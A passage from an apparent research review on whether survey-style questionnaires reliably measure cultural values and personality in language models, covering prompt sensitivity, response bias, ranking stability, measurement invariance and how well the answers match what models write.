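| Option labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Answers to value questions were less stable under every kind of change. Changes to layout affected them more than paraphrasing did, even though changing the spacing doesn't change a question's meaning.

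The low scores for option order should be read with more caution. When Kamal and colleagues shuffled the options, they kept track of the correct answer "when one exists", but value questions have no correct answer. If they compared letters on those questions, a model that always chose "agree" would look inconsistent because the letter for "agree" kept changing, while a model that always chose A would look consistent. The low score of 0.328 would then suggest that models tended to keep the same answer when the order changed. The studies by Rupprecht and colleagues and by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are better evidence that order matters.

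Researchers' technical choices also affect the results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in five countries. The results changed significantly depending on whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and whether the software took the most likely token or drew one at random. Two common measures of the distance between models and people also correlated only weakly, so two researchers analysing the same answers could disagree about which country a model resembles most.

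Models may answer more consistently in concrete scenarios than on questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt, written by five different language models. Scores varied by 9.3% of their average on a Schwartz questionnaire and by 2.5% for decisions in short scenarios. The two percentages come from different scales, so the comparison is only rough.

### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

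In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions that researchers make when they compare models with cultures. The first, stability, is that the result does not depend on how a question is presented. The second, extrapolability, is that a model's match with a culture on a few issues predicts its match on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a chosen country. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

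The stability test used 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA. It reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its wording. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of the 15 countries in the data had a standard deviation of 0.114, which is roughly the typical difference between a country and the average of all 15. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

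In a second test, on hiring, GPT-4o rewrote job application letters to express opposite ends of Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models then rated the two versions. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on some dimensions (0.770 for long-term orientation) and almost none on others (0.015 for power distance). The role given in the prompt (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach) also affected the ratings. A career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably want different things from a letter, though Khan and colleagues call such changes of role trivial. These results show that a preference depends on the task, not that it is random.

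The extrapolability test provides weaker evidence against the models. Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores. Groups based on only a few of the six dimensions matched the groups based on all six little better than chance, but the same was true of real human scores. Hofstede's dimensions describe different aspects of a culture, so a country's score on one may not predict its score on another. The result is a good reason not to call a model or a country "Western" because of its individualism score alone.

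Steerability failed more clearly. When one published prompt told the models to take on a culture, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Software that improved the prompt and added examples reduced the ratio to 1.94. Another country's survey results would have predicted a country's answers better than a model told to represent that country. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model's single answers with figures for whole countries, a problem that Daryani and colleagues avoided by asking for percentages.

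Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. That claim came from choices between two options, such as saving people in one country or in another. Khan and colleagues compared a four-point scale that made GPT-4o favour one side with a five-point scale that included "no preference". On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" in every comparison between the 11 countries.

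GPT-4o may have a lean despite its neutral answers, because "no preference" is the obviously acceptable reply. The model might still favour one country when it has to allocate something between them. The forced choices do not prove a deep bias, since even a faint tendency would have to come out as a preference. A study that reports only one format therefore leaves out relevant evidence.

### Comparing the noise with the differences between models

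Almost every measurement varies a little, so researchers need to know whether the variation is large compared with the differences they want to detect. Nguyen and Ahmad tried to find this out for the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They tested 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured three kinds of spread for each question, all as standard deviations.

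- Seed spread is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt ten times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the software's random draw.
- Prompt spread is how much the answers vary over 30 versions of the instruction before the question. The versions combine ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with three tones.
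- Between-model spread is how much the 12 models' average answers to the question differ from each other.

The neutral tone was the one that Tao and colleagues had used. The friendly tone included phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one told the model to answer "directly and decisively". Nguyen and Ahmad then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

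noise-to-signal ratio = (seed spread + prompt spread) / between-model spread

When the ratio is above 1, the variation within one model is larger than the typical difference between models, so a single answer is poor evidence that the model differs from the others. Of the 120 combinations of model and question, 117 had enough answers to calculate a ratio. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of them (42%) and above 2 in 14. The questions about abortion and national goals had the highest typical ratios, and the one about qualities to encourage in children had the lowest.

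Larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on only two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded it on one, but that result may be too favourable because Anthropic does not let users set a seed. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore ran Claude at fixed settings and recorded no seed spread.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride.

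Paraphrasing a survey question to avoid refusals may make its answers less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God", partly because AceGPT often refused the survey's own wording, "How important is God in your life?". The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they returned to the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95 and abortion became the noisiest question.

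### Two objections to the ratio

The first objection concerns the addition. Suppose that a model has a seed spread of 0.4 and a prompt spread of 0.9 on some question, and the between-model spread is 1.0. (These numbers are invented.) Adding the two kinds of noise gives a ratio of (0.4 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.3, well above the limit. But when two sources of variation are independent, they sometimes cancel each other out, and statisticians usually combine them as the root of the sum of squares:

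√(0.4² + 0.9²) / 1.0 = √0.97 ≈ 0.98

The same model now passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition as a cautious upper limit on the noise, which makes it easier for a question to fail. Combining their published spreads with the second formula reduces the number of failures from 49 to about 37 of 117. That is still almost a third, so their main finding does not depend on the formula, although the formula does change several individual verdicts.

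The second objection is more serious. Didenko and colleagues call the limit "panel-relative" because the between-model spread depends on which models the researchers included. Suppose every model rates the importance of independence at about 9 out of 10, each model's rating varies by 0.2 between prompts, and the models' averages differ by only 0.1. The ratio is 2, which looks like a failure due to noise, even though all the models gave nearly the same answer every time. Adding one very unusual model would increase the between-model spread and make the others appear more reliable, although their answers had not changed.

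The ratio can also make a model look consistent when its answers change often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable under 25 of the 29 alternative instructions. Its ratio on that question was only 0.57 because the models differed so much from one another.

The ratio is a reasonable test of whether GPT-4o is more secular than Claude. To test whether GPT-4o is closer to Sweden than to Pakistan, researchers should compare the noise with the differences between countries, as Khan and colleagues did.

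### Do the models keep their order?

Didenko and colleagues used rankings to assess reliability. Their question set, GYROval, has 224 scenarios. Half place a model between sacred and secular values, and half place it between obedient and emancipative values. The scenarios cover seven topics and give the model one of four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf or judging someone else's behaviour. The pole share here is the share of secular and emancipative choices. Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

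The researchers ranked the models separately under each condition and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*. Leaving out a correction for ties, the formula is

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *n* is the number of models and *m* the number of conditions. To get *S*, they added each model's ranks over all the conditions, subtracted the average total from each, and summed the squares of the differences. *W* is 1 if every condition puts the models in the same order. For unrelated rankings it averages 1/*m*, so with only two conditions it averages about 0.5 by chance. The last column of the table shows the value that random rankings exceed only 5% of the time.

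| What changed | Conditions | *W*, obedient–emancipative | *W*, sacred–secular | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.373 |
| Topic | 7 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.219 |
| Language | 2 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.764 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.764 |

Every result is above the chance limit, but rankings can exceed that limit while agreeing only weakly. On the sacred–secular axis, *W* was 0.510 across the four roles, which means the average correlation between two roles' rankings was only 0.35. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because each role has its own scenarios and 28 scenarios per axis cannot measure a model perfectly. Didenko and colleagues estimated that even perfectly steady models would reach an average correlation of only 0.56. The observed correlation is lower than that, so the role did affect the rankings.

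Changing the role mostly affected the middle of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles on both axes, and GPT-5 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro stayed in the bottom quarter of the obedient–emancipative axis. But T-lite, a smaller model, ranged from 4th to 19th on that axis depending on the role, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranged from 4th to 18th on the other axis.

The scores themselves changed a great deal with the model's role and the topic. Averaged over all models and both axes, the pole share was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent for a user and 0.797 when it judged someone else's behaviour. Scores also ranged from 0.549 on scientific topics to 0.756 on family ones. Each role and topic has different scenarios, which may explain part of these gaps. Either way, a developer could raise a model's score by more than 20% of the scale just by choosing different scenarios.

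These results do not contradict Nguyen and Ahmad's. Didenko and colleagues used a single prompt template, which excluded rewording, the main source of noise in the other study. They also compared rankings, which can stay the same when a change moves every model by a similar amount in the same direction.

### Could a habit produce a stable ranking?

A model's place in the ranking might be stable because of its values or because of some other consistent habit. GYROval presented the two options of each scenario in a fixed order. Didenko and colleagues had tried both orders in a pilot and found no substantial effect, but their records do not show how many scenarios or models the pilot covered, or the smallest effect it could have detected.

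The fixed order matters because the secular or emancipative option usually came second. A keyword check could identify that option in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them (91.5%). The second option was also slightly longer on average and used more cautious language. A model that tends to choose the second option, longer answers or cautious wording would therefore appear more secular and emancipative than it is.

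Take two invented models with no values at all. One picks the second option 80% of the time, and the other picks it 60% of the time. If the counted option comes second in 91.5% of the scenarios, their pole shares are

0.915 × 0.8 + 0.085 × 0.2 ≈ 0.75

0.915 × 0.6 + 0.085 × 0.4 ≈ 0.58

The first model would rank above the second in nearly every role, topic and language, and Kendall's *W* would be high. This is a realistic worry because models differ in their position biases, and the differences that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw between models largely disappeared once they averaged over option orders.

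However, a position habit cannot explain all of the results. It would give a model about the same score in every role, but A-vibe, a Russian model, shifted by half the scale between roles on the sacred–secular axis. The middle of the ranking was also less steady than the ends, which a habit would not cause. The models must therefore also have responded to the content of the scenarios. It is still unknown how much of the gap between, say, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 comes from a position habit.

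Didenko and colleagues asked most models each question 30 times in the same order, and at temperature zero the answers hardly varied. With the same number of queries, they could have tested the effect of position by asking each question 15 times in each order. They plan to repeat the test on some of the models with both orders. If the models at the top and bottom stay there, position can no longer explain their ranks.

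### Which claims survive

The most secure result is that the models fall in the self-expression half of the map. With the neutral prompts, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were there, including models from American, French and Chinese developers. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed the models further in the same direction. The result is less certain for individual models. Google's Gemma 2 2B was only 0.88 units from the middle of the self-expression axis, and a shift as large as Mistral's could move it into the other half. All of this evidence comes from the same ten questions in English, so it shows that these questions reliably get self-expressive answers but doesn't establish why.

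Claims about the extremes of a ranking are plausible but provisional. It is reasonable to say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose secular and emancipative options more often than nearly all the other models in every role that Didenko and colleagues tested, but it is unclear whether it would still do so if the options were reversed or the prompt reworded. Claims about the middle of the ranking are much weaker, since a model that can move from 19th to 4th has no meaningful rank.

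A model's exact position on the map changes with the wording of the prompt, so a region would represent it more accurately than a point. In Tao and colleagues' results, GPT-4o was only 0.01 units closer to Finland than to Andorra, and a friendlier prompt could easily reverse that. Their units may not match Nguyen and Ahmad's, because one study calculated its map from individual answers and the other from country averages, but no plausible conversion would make such a small difference meaningful.

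Nguyen and Ahmad suggest leaving out any question on which a model's noise-to-signal ratio is above 1. In their data, this would typically remove four of the ten questions. The four would differ from model to model, so two models would no longer be compared on the same questions. Averaging each model's answers over many wordings and both directions of every scale avoids that problem, and the spread of those answers shows how large the region should be.

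## Whether the answers measure a value at all

Averaging over many wordings makes a score steadier, but a steady score can still measure the wrong thing. A model that picks 4 on every five-point scale gets the same score each time, whatever the questions are about. Validity is how far a measurement captures what researchers say it captures. It is harder to check than reliability, because nobody can look up a model's real values and compare them with its score.

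### Separating a trait from a habit

A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one option position, regardless of the question's content. People have these biases too, and psychologists detect them with reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. A questionnaire might measure neuroticism with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person would agree with the first and disagree with the second, but someone who tends to agree regardless of content would agree with both.

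Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this idea to test models' personality scores. They treat each answer *x* as a trait plus a response bias plus noise:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *m* is the middle of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait, *b* is the response bias and *ε* is random noise. The key *k* is 1 for an ordinary, forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Over many items the noise mostly averages out, so the average answers to forward items (*F*) and reverse items (*R*) are

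*F* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. Solving the equations gives an estimate of each:

*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

The table applies this to three invented respondents on a scale of 1 to 5, where *m* is 3.

| Average on forward items | Average on reverse items | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items alone |
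|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The respondents in the top two rows would get the same high score on a questionnaire with only forward items, even though the one who averages 4 on both forward and reversed items has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1.

### What 56 models did

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 openly available models and 10 commercial ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They used 29 instruments (scales or tasks that each measure one trait). Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire, and 24 measured willingness to take risks, some through questions about it and some through choices between gambles. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 people on risk.

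Their main test looks at how *F* and *R* vary together from one respondent to the next. If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with a high *F* have a low *R*, and the correlation *ρ* is negative. If they differ mostly in response bias, it is positive. The share of the variation that comes from bias is

bias share = (1 + *ρ*) / 2

For neuroticism, *ρ* was −0.82 among people and 0.68 among models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five personality traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between models. Five of the models gave every item the same number, but excluding them lowers the models' range only to about 78–87%.

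These percentages are shares of the variation between models, so they do not measure how large the bias is. If every developer trained its model to be equally calm, the models would barely differ in neuroticism, and even a small response bias would account for nearly all the variation. The most capable models did better on the size of the bias. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the typical commercial model had about as much bias as the typical person, while on openness and extraversion it had roughly twice as much. Meyer and colleagues find a wider gap when they compare models with the average of all human respondents, but people's opposite response habits cancel out in that average. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger ones had only slightly less bias, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

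The cause is unclear. Developers train chat models to be agreeable, which might make them say yes too often, but some of the models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement.

The same bias can make a standard check on questionnaires misleading. The check, Cronbach's α, rises when answers to the items of a scale correlate with one another. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' α was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally indicate a very good scale. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and on one task α was −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' consistency, compared with −0.41 for people. Meyer and colleagues found much the same pattern under ten ways of presenting the questions, and trouble with words like "not" did not explain it.

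According to one analysis, the psychological profiles of language models are artefacts of the test rather than properties of the models. This conclusion is well supported for rankings of models by personality or appetite for risk. It is less convincing for tendencies that nearly all models share, because the analysis mostly concerns how models differ.

### Would cultural values fare better?

This study tested personality and risk preference but no cultural values, so we can't tell from it whether answers to cultural questions measure a value. The size of the bias also varied by subject, averaging 0.51 for risk and 0.30 for personality across the instruments with both kinds of item.

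To extend the test, researchers would need value questions in both directions. For example, a model would have to judge both the statement that adult children have a duty to care for their parents and the statement that they have no such duty. A sample of people would need to answer the same pairs, since people don't treat reversed statements as perfect opposites either. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) already labels each World Values Survey question as counting for or against particular Schwartz values, so a researcher could pick equal numbers of each kind. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method, keeping the wording and reversing the answer scale on half the items, but they have not tested it.

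The ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map don't all list their answers in the same direction, which partly protects the results from a model's preference for options in a certain position. In the survey's usual order, the self-expressive answer comes first on happiness, trust and petitions, and last on homosexuality. All nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last option. That preference would push a model towards survival values on three of those four questions, so it probably did not produce the lean towards self-expression. It could, however, make a model look more secular than it is, because the last option is the secular one on abortion, national pride and respect for authority, and only the question about God runs the other way.

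Schwartz's portraits all run in one direction, but value researchers have another remedy. They subtract each respondent's average answer from that respondent's scores. If a bias *b* adds the same amount to every answer, it disappears:

(*θ*₁ + *b*) − (*θ*ₐ + *b*) = *θ*₁ − *θ*ₐ

where *θ*₁ is one value and *θ*ₐ is the respondent's average over all values. What remains is how much a respondent puts one value above the others, which is what Schwartz's theory is about anyway. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models tend to put benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) above power and achievement. A habit of giving high numbers could not produce that order, because it would raise power as much as benevolence.

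A model might answer consistently only because it picks the most acceptable answer each time, and reverse-keyed items don't rule this out. Such a model will agree that helping others matters and disagree that it doesn't. Meyer and colleagues' equations count this as a trait. Han and colleagues found that models can identify almost perfectly which trait an item measures, so even a well-balanced questionnaire might record only what a model has learned to present as good.

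### Do the answers fit together?

People's values are correlated. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is also more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. If a model's answers express values the way people's do, they should show similar correlations, even if the model is more or less religious than the average person.

Libovický tested this with 143 World Values Survey questions and four small models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered the whole questionnaire many times, each time in a single conversation that counted as one respondent. Libovický then used three measures to compare the models with people in several countries.

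The mean squared difference compares average answers. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, *a*ⱼ is the model's average on question *j*, *h*ⱼ is the human average and *n* is the number of questions:

MSD = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ)²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how two sets of respondents spread their answers over the options. If a share *p*ᵢ of one set and *q*ᵢ of the other choose option *i*, then

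KL = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The measure is zero when the shares are identical and becomes large when one set often gives an answer that the other almost never gives. Swapping the two sets changes the result, so the distance between the United States and Britain is either 0.07 or 0.15, depending on the order.

The self-correlation distance, which Libovický devised, compares the connections between answers. For every pair of questions *j* and *k*, it takes the correlation *C*ⱼₖ between the answers, across people for a country and across conversations for a model. It then measures how far the two tables of correlations differ:

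distance = √(Σⱼₖ (*C*ⱼₖ(model) − *C*ⱼₖ(people))²)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that answers about religion and working mothers correlate at 0.3 among people and 0.9 in a model. The model's averages on both questions could match people's exactly, and the first two measures could both be zero, but the pair would still add (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 to the sum.

This table compares the two models with people in the United States. The models answered in English, gave reasons before each answer, and drew their tokens at random.

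| Compared with the United States | Mean squared difference | KL divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| People in Britain | 0.009 | 0.07 or 0.15 | 0.79 |
| People in Iran | 0.046 | 0.34 or 0.41 | 0.95 |

Mistral's average answers were closer to Americans' than Iranians' answers were, and about as close as some Western countries' answers are to each other. A mean squared difference of 0.022 corresponds to a typical gap of about 15% of the scale. But the correlations among Mistral's answers were unlike those in any of the human populations. Its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while the distances between countries ran from 0.64 to 0.95. Most of its correlations were too strong, as if each conversation had produced an exaggerated persona with a position on everything.

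Libovický interprets this as a model generating typical cases instead of the inconsistent mixture found in a real population. The design may have added to the effect, because a model's earlier answers remained in the conversation. A model that started with high numbers by chance might have continued to give them. A response bias that varies between conversations in this way would create correlations between unrelated questions. Asking each question in a new conversation would prevent this, but there would then be no single respondent whose answers could be correlated.

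A short distance can also be misleading, because weak correlations tend to shorten it whatever their pattern. When Llama 3 gave numbers without reasons, its distance from China was 0.93, which is within the range of distances between countries. But its correlations were weaker overall than those in any of the six countries (0.90 on Libovický's measure of strength, against 1.13 for China). Researchers should report the strength of the correlations along with the distance.

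The way the software chose tokens made as much difference as the choice of model. When Mistral gave reasons but always took the most likely token, its mean squared difference from the United States rose from 0.022 to 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most distant pair of countries. A single answer must be a whole number on the scale, so it often misses an average that falls between two options. The measures can also rank the methods differently. For Llama 3 without reasons, random sampling reduced the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but raised the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99.

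Libovický needed about 100 conversations for a stable mean squared difference and several hundred for a stable KL divergence. Most earlier studies used between one and ten samples. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for their cultural map, so they may have overstated how far the models were from some countries. Their averaging over ten prompts would have reduced this problem.

### Evidence that models can be coherent

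Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, got a more favourable result with a longer Schwartz questionnaire that uses 57 portraits to measure 19 values. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, where neighbours such as self-direction and stimulation tend to go together in the same person and opposites such as self-direction and conformity tend to conflict. Surveys in many countries have reproduced this circle.

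Rozen and colleagues gave the questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, 300 times with each of five prompts. They plotted the 19 values on a flat chart, placing strongly correlated values close together. They then rotated and shifted each chart to fit one made from the answers of 53,472 people, and added up the squared distances that remained. A sum of 0 would mean a perfect match.

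With the plain questionnaire, the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.92, so the models did not reproduce the circle. The researchers also used a prompt they call a value anchor, which told the model to answer as a person who cared about one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", with a different value in each run. With the anchor, the scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.23. The models rated the chosen value and its neighbours higher and the opposite values lower, although the prompt gave no instructions about the other values. Giving the model a name or a short biography usually worked better than the plain prompt, but less well than the anchor.

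So a model can play a person with coherent values, but it may not have coherent values when nobody assigns it a role. Rozen and colleagues say that models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. The differences between runs came from the anchors, so the correlations show which values the model groups together when it plays people. It could have learned these groupings from stories and arguments, or from papers about Schwartz's circle. Libovický did not assign roles and found connections between values that were unlike those in people, so the two studies agree more than they seem to.

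Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested models without assigning them roles. They had GPT-4 write and translate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and checked whether a model supported the same side across paraphrases, related questions, languages and formats. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if the answers never change and about 0.46 if they flip completely. On related questions about the same US topic, average inconsistency was 0.29 for 84 people, 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 70B and 0.12 for the version without post-training. On paraphrases, the large models were at least as consistent as a separate group of 81 people.

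This is the best evidence against the idea that models answer value questions at random, but the comparison with people is biased in the models' favour. A person's answer counted as entirely yes or entirely no, while a model's answer was a set of probabilities. A model that gives "yes" 55% and "no" 45% on every question would score as almost perfectly consistent without favouring either side by much. This could explain why the models without post-training scored so well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such models spread their probabilities almost evenly once option order is averaged out.

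A habit of saying yes could also make chat models look consistent. Moore and colleagues found that the models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. But in the US questions, "yes" meant support for the topic 94% of the time for uncontroversial topics and only 65% of the time for controversial ones, so a model that always said yes would also look more consistent on uncontroversial topics. This habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both people and chat models were consistent about women's rights and inconsistent about euthanasia, which suggests that the models were responding to the content.

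Moore and colleagues also tried to steer models by adding the name of a Schwartz value, such as "universalism", to the questions, but the relevant name had no more influence than unrelated ones. Rozen and colleagues' anchors probably worked better because they described what a person cares about in ordinary words. Neither group says that models hold values. Moore and colleagues consider consistency necessary for having a value but not sufficient.

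### The dispute over the human surveys

Everything so far treats the human answers as a dependable yardstick. Survey researchers disagree about that too, and part of the dispute concerns the values on the cultural map. Its usual form is a question about measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The standard test assumes that an answer *x* in country *g* depends on an underlying value *η*:

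*x* = *τ*g + *λ*g*η* + *ε*

*τ*g is the country's starting level for that question, and *λ*g is how strongly the value affects the answer. Suppose people in two countries care equally about equality, but those in one tend to agree with an interviewer out of politeness, so they answer half a point higher. This country-wide response bias raises their *τ* by 0.5 and makes the country look more egalitarian than it is.

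Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance. At the configural level, the same questions belong together in every country. At the metric level, the loadings *λ* are also equal across countries, so a one-point difference means the same everywhere. At the scalar level, the intercepts *τ* are equal too. On the strict view, researchers can compare countries' averages only at this third level.

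Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, applied this test to an index that Welzel built from twelve World Values Survey questions. The index covers personal autonomy, gender equality, freedom of choice in private life and having a say in public affairs, and is closely related to the map's self-expression axis. It was not comparable across countries or cultural zones, and according to the paper's supplement, it failed even at the configural level. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes similar trouble with the self-expression index. He and Hermann Dülmer could not get their statistical model to produce a solution because the countries differed too much. Sokolov did find that researchers can compare one part of the emancipative index across countries if they allow small differences in *τ* and *λ*. This "pro-choice" part covers the acceptability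 of homosexuality, abortion and divorce.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, reply that the test is too strict. When nearly everyone in a country picks the lowest number on an answer scale, their answers vary too little to correlate much with answers to other questions. The country then fails the test even if its people understood the question. They think the index should be judged by whether it relates to other things, such as democracy, in the way that theory predicts.

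They also deny that the parts of an index have to correlate. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) uses alcohol as an example. A survey can add up people's units of beer, wine and spirits to get their total consumption, whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. On this view, emancipative values are a sum of several freedoms, not one hidden attitude that causes all twelve answers. But the usual statistical tests can then no longer show whether such an index is any good, as Sokolov (2021) notes in *Comparability of Formative Measures*.

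Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues never properly justify treating the index as a sum, and that statisticians already have methods for scales with few options and fixed ends. Most importantly, they argue that the alternative test, checking an index against democracy, requires comparing countries' scores and so assumes that the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) add that results can match a theory's predictions and still be biased. For example, if people in some countries tend to agree with everything, their scores on two unrelated questionnaires will rise together and seem to confirm a link.

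*Against the Mainstream* (2023), a rejoinder by Welzel and two colleagues, restates the argument about the ends of scales as a mathematical proof. Neither side has conceded, but Bratt's newer results suggest that the dispute matters more in some cases than in others. Using answers from 546,954 people in 39 European countries, Bratt compared simple country averages for social and political trust with scores that allow for differences in *τ* and *λ*. The two were almost indistinguishable, though the simple averages could make the results look more certain than they were. Trust in Europe is an easier case than sexual morality or obedience worldwide, so the finding supports using averages for similar countries more than it supports the full cultural map.

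### Comparing models with a disputed yardstick

If the strict view is right, a model's distance from a country on the map combines at least a difference in values, the country's way of answering surveys and the model's own response bias. A small difference between two distances, such as GPT-4o's distances from Finland and Andorra, then means very little. It is harder to explain by survey habits and response bias alone why models are much closer to the Netherlands than to Jordan. Part of that contrast comes from questions about homosexuality and abortion, which belong to the only part of the index that passed Sokolov's test.

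These questions work best for comparing countries, but they may be among the worst for comparing models with countries, because they are difficult to put to models. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, one model always refused to answer them, and abortion was the noisiest of the map's ten questions.

Welzel and colleagues' more relaxed standard does not transfer easily to models either. They defend it partly by arguing that individual errors cancel out in a country's average because thousands of people make different errors. Averaging a thousand answers from one model to the same question cancels only the random variation between answers. It does not remove the model's response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found keeps much the same direction and size within a questionnaire.

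Comparisons that don't rely on differences between countries are safer. A researcher can give two models the same English questions, worded in both directions and asked in several orders, and report which model more often puts independence above obedience, without comparing either model with a country. A researcher can also compare a model with groups inside one country who answered the same questionnaire in the same language, although groups can differ in their answering habits too.

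Calling the result a value requires more evidence. Under the strict standard, a model counts as another group of respondents, and its answers must be related to one another in the same way as people's answers. In Libovický's tests, they mostly were not. Welzel's standard puts less weight on these relationships but requires the score to predict something outside the questionnaire. For a model, that would be the advice it gives and the choices it makes in ordinary use, which questionnaire scores have so far predicted poorly.

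## Whether questionnaire answers match what models write and do

People ask chatbots to summarise a speech, draft a difficult letter or help them decide whether to leave a marriage. Few ask one to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, as a questionnaire might. If a model's questionnaire answers express something like a value, they should help to predict what it writes for users. A good test needs questionnaire answers and written responses from the same model on the same subject, and a fair way to compare a number with a paragraph. Most of the evidence meets only some of these conditions.

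### Summaries by GPT-3

The earliest evidence comes from a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with very little post-training. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) asked the model to summarise short texts with clear moral commitments. They repeated this several times for each text and judged as a group whether the summaries kept the original values.

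| Text | Value in the original | Summaries that kept it | One of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian gun law | Public safety comes before gun ownership | 4 of 6 | A warning that the government will end the right to self-defence |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | Criticism of men's wish to dominate women | 3 of 9 | A claim that women find "nice" men boring and prefer dangerous ones |
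| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | A constitutional and humanitarian duty to help | 6 of 20 | A call to limit immigration |
| French government text on secularism | Secularism unites the country | 1 of 12 | A claim that many people see Muslims as a threat |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | Equal rights to decide how many children to have | 7 of 8 | A complaint that the UN's opinions about women are all bad |

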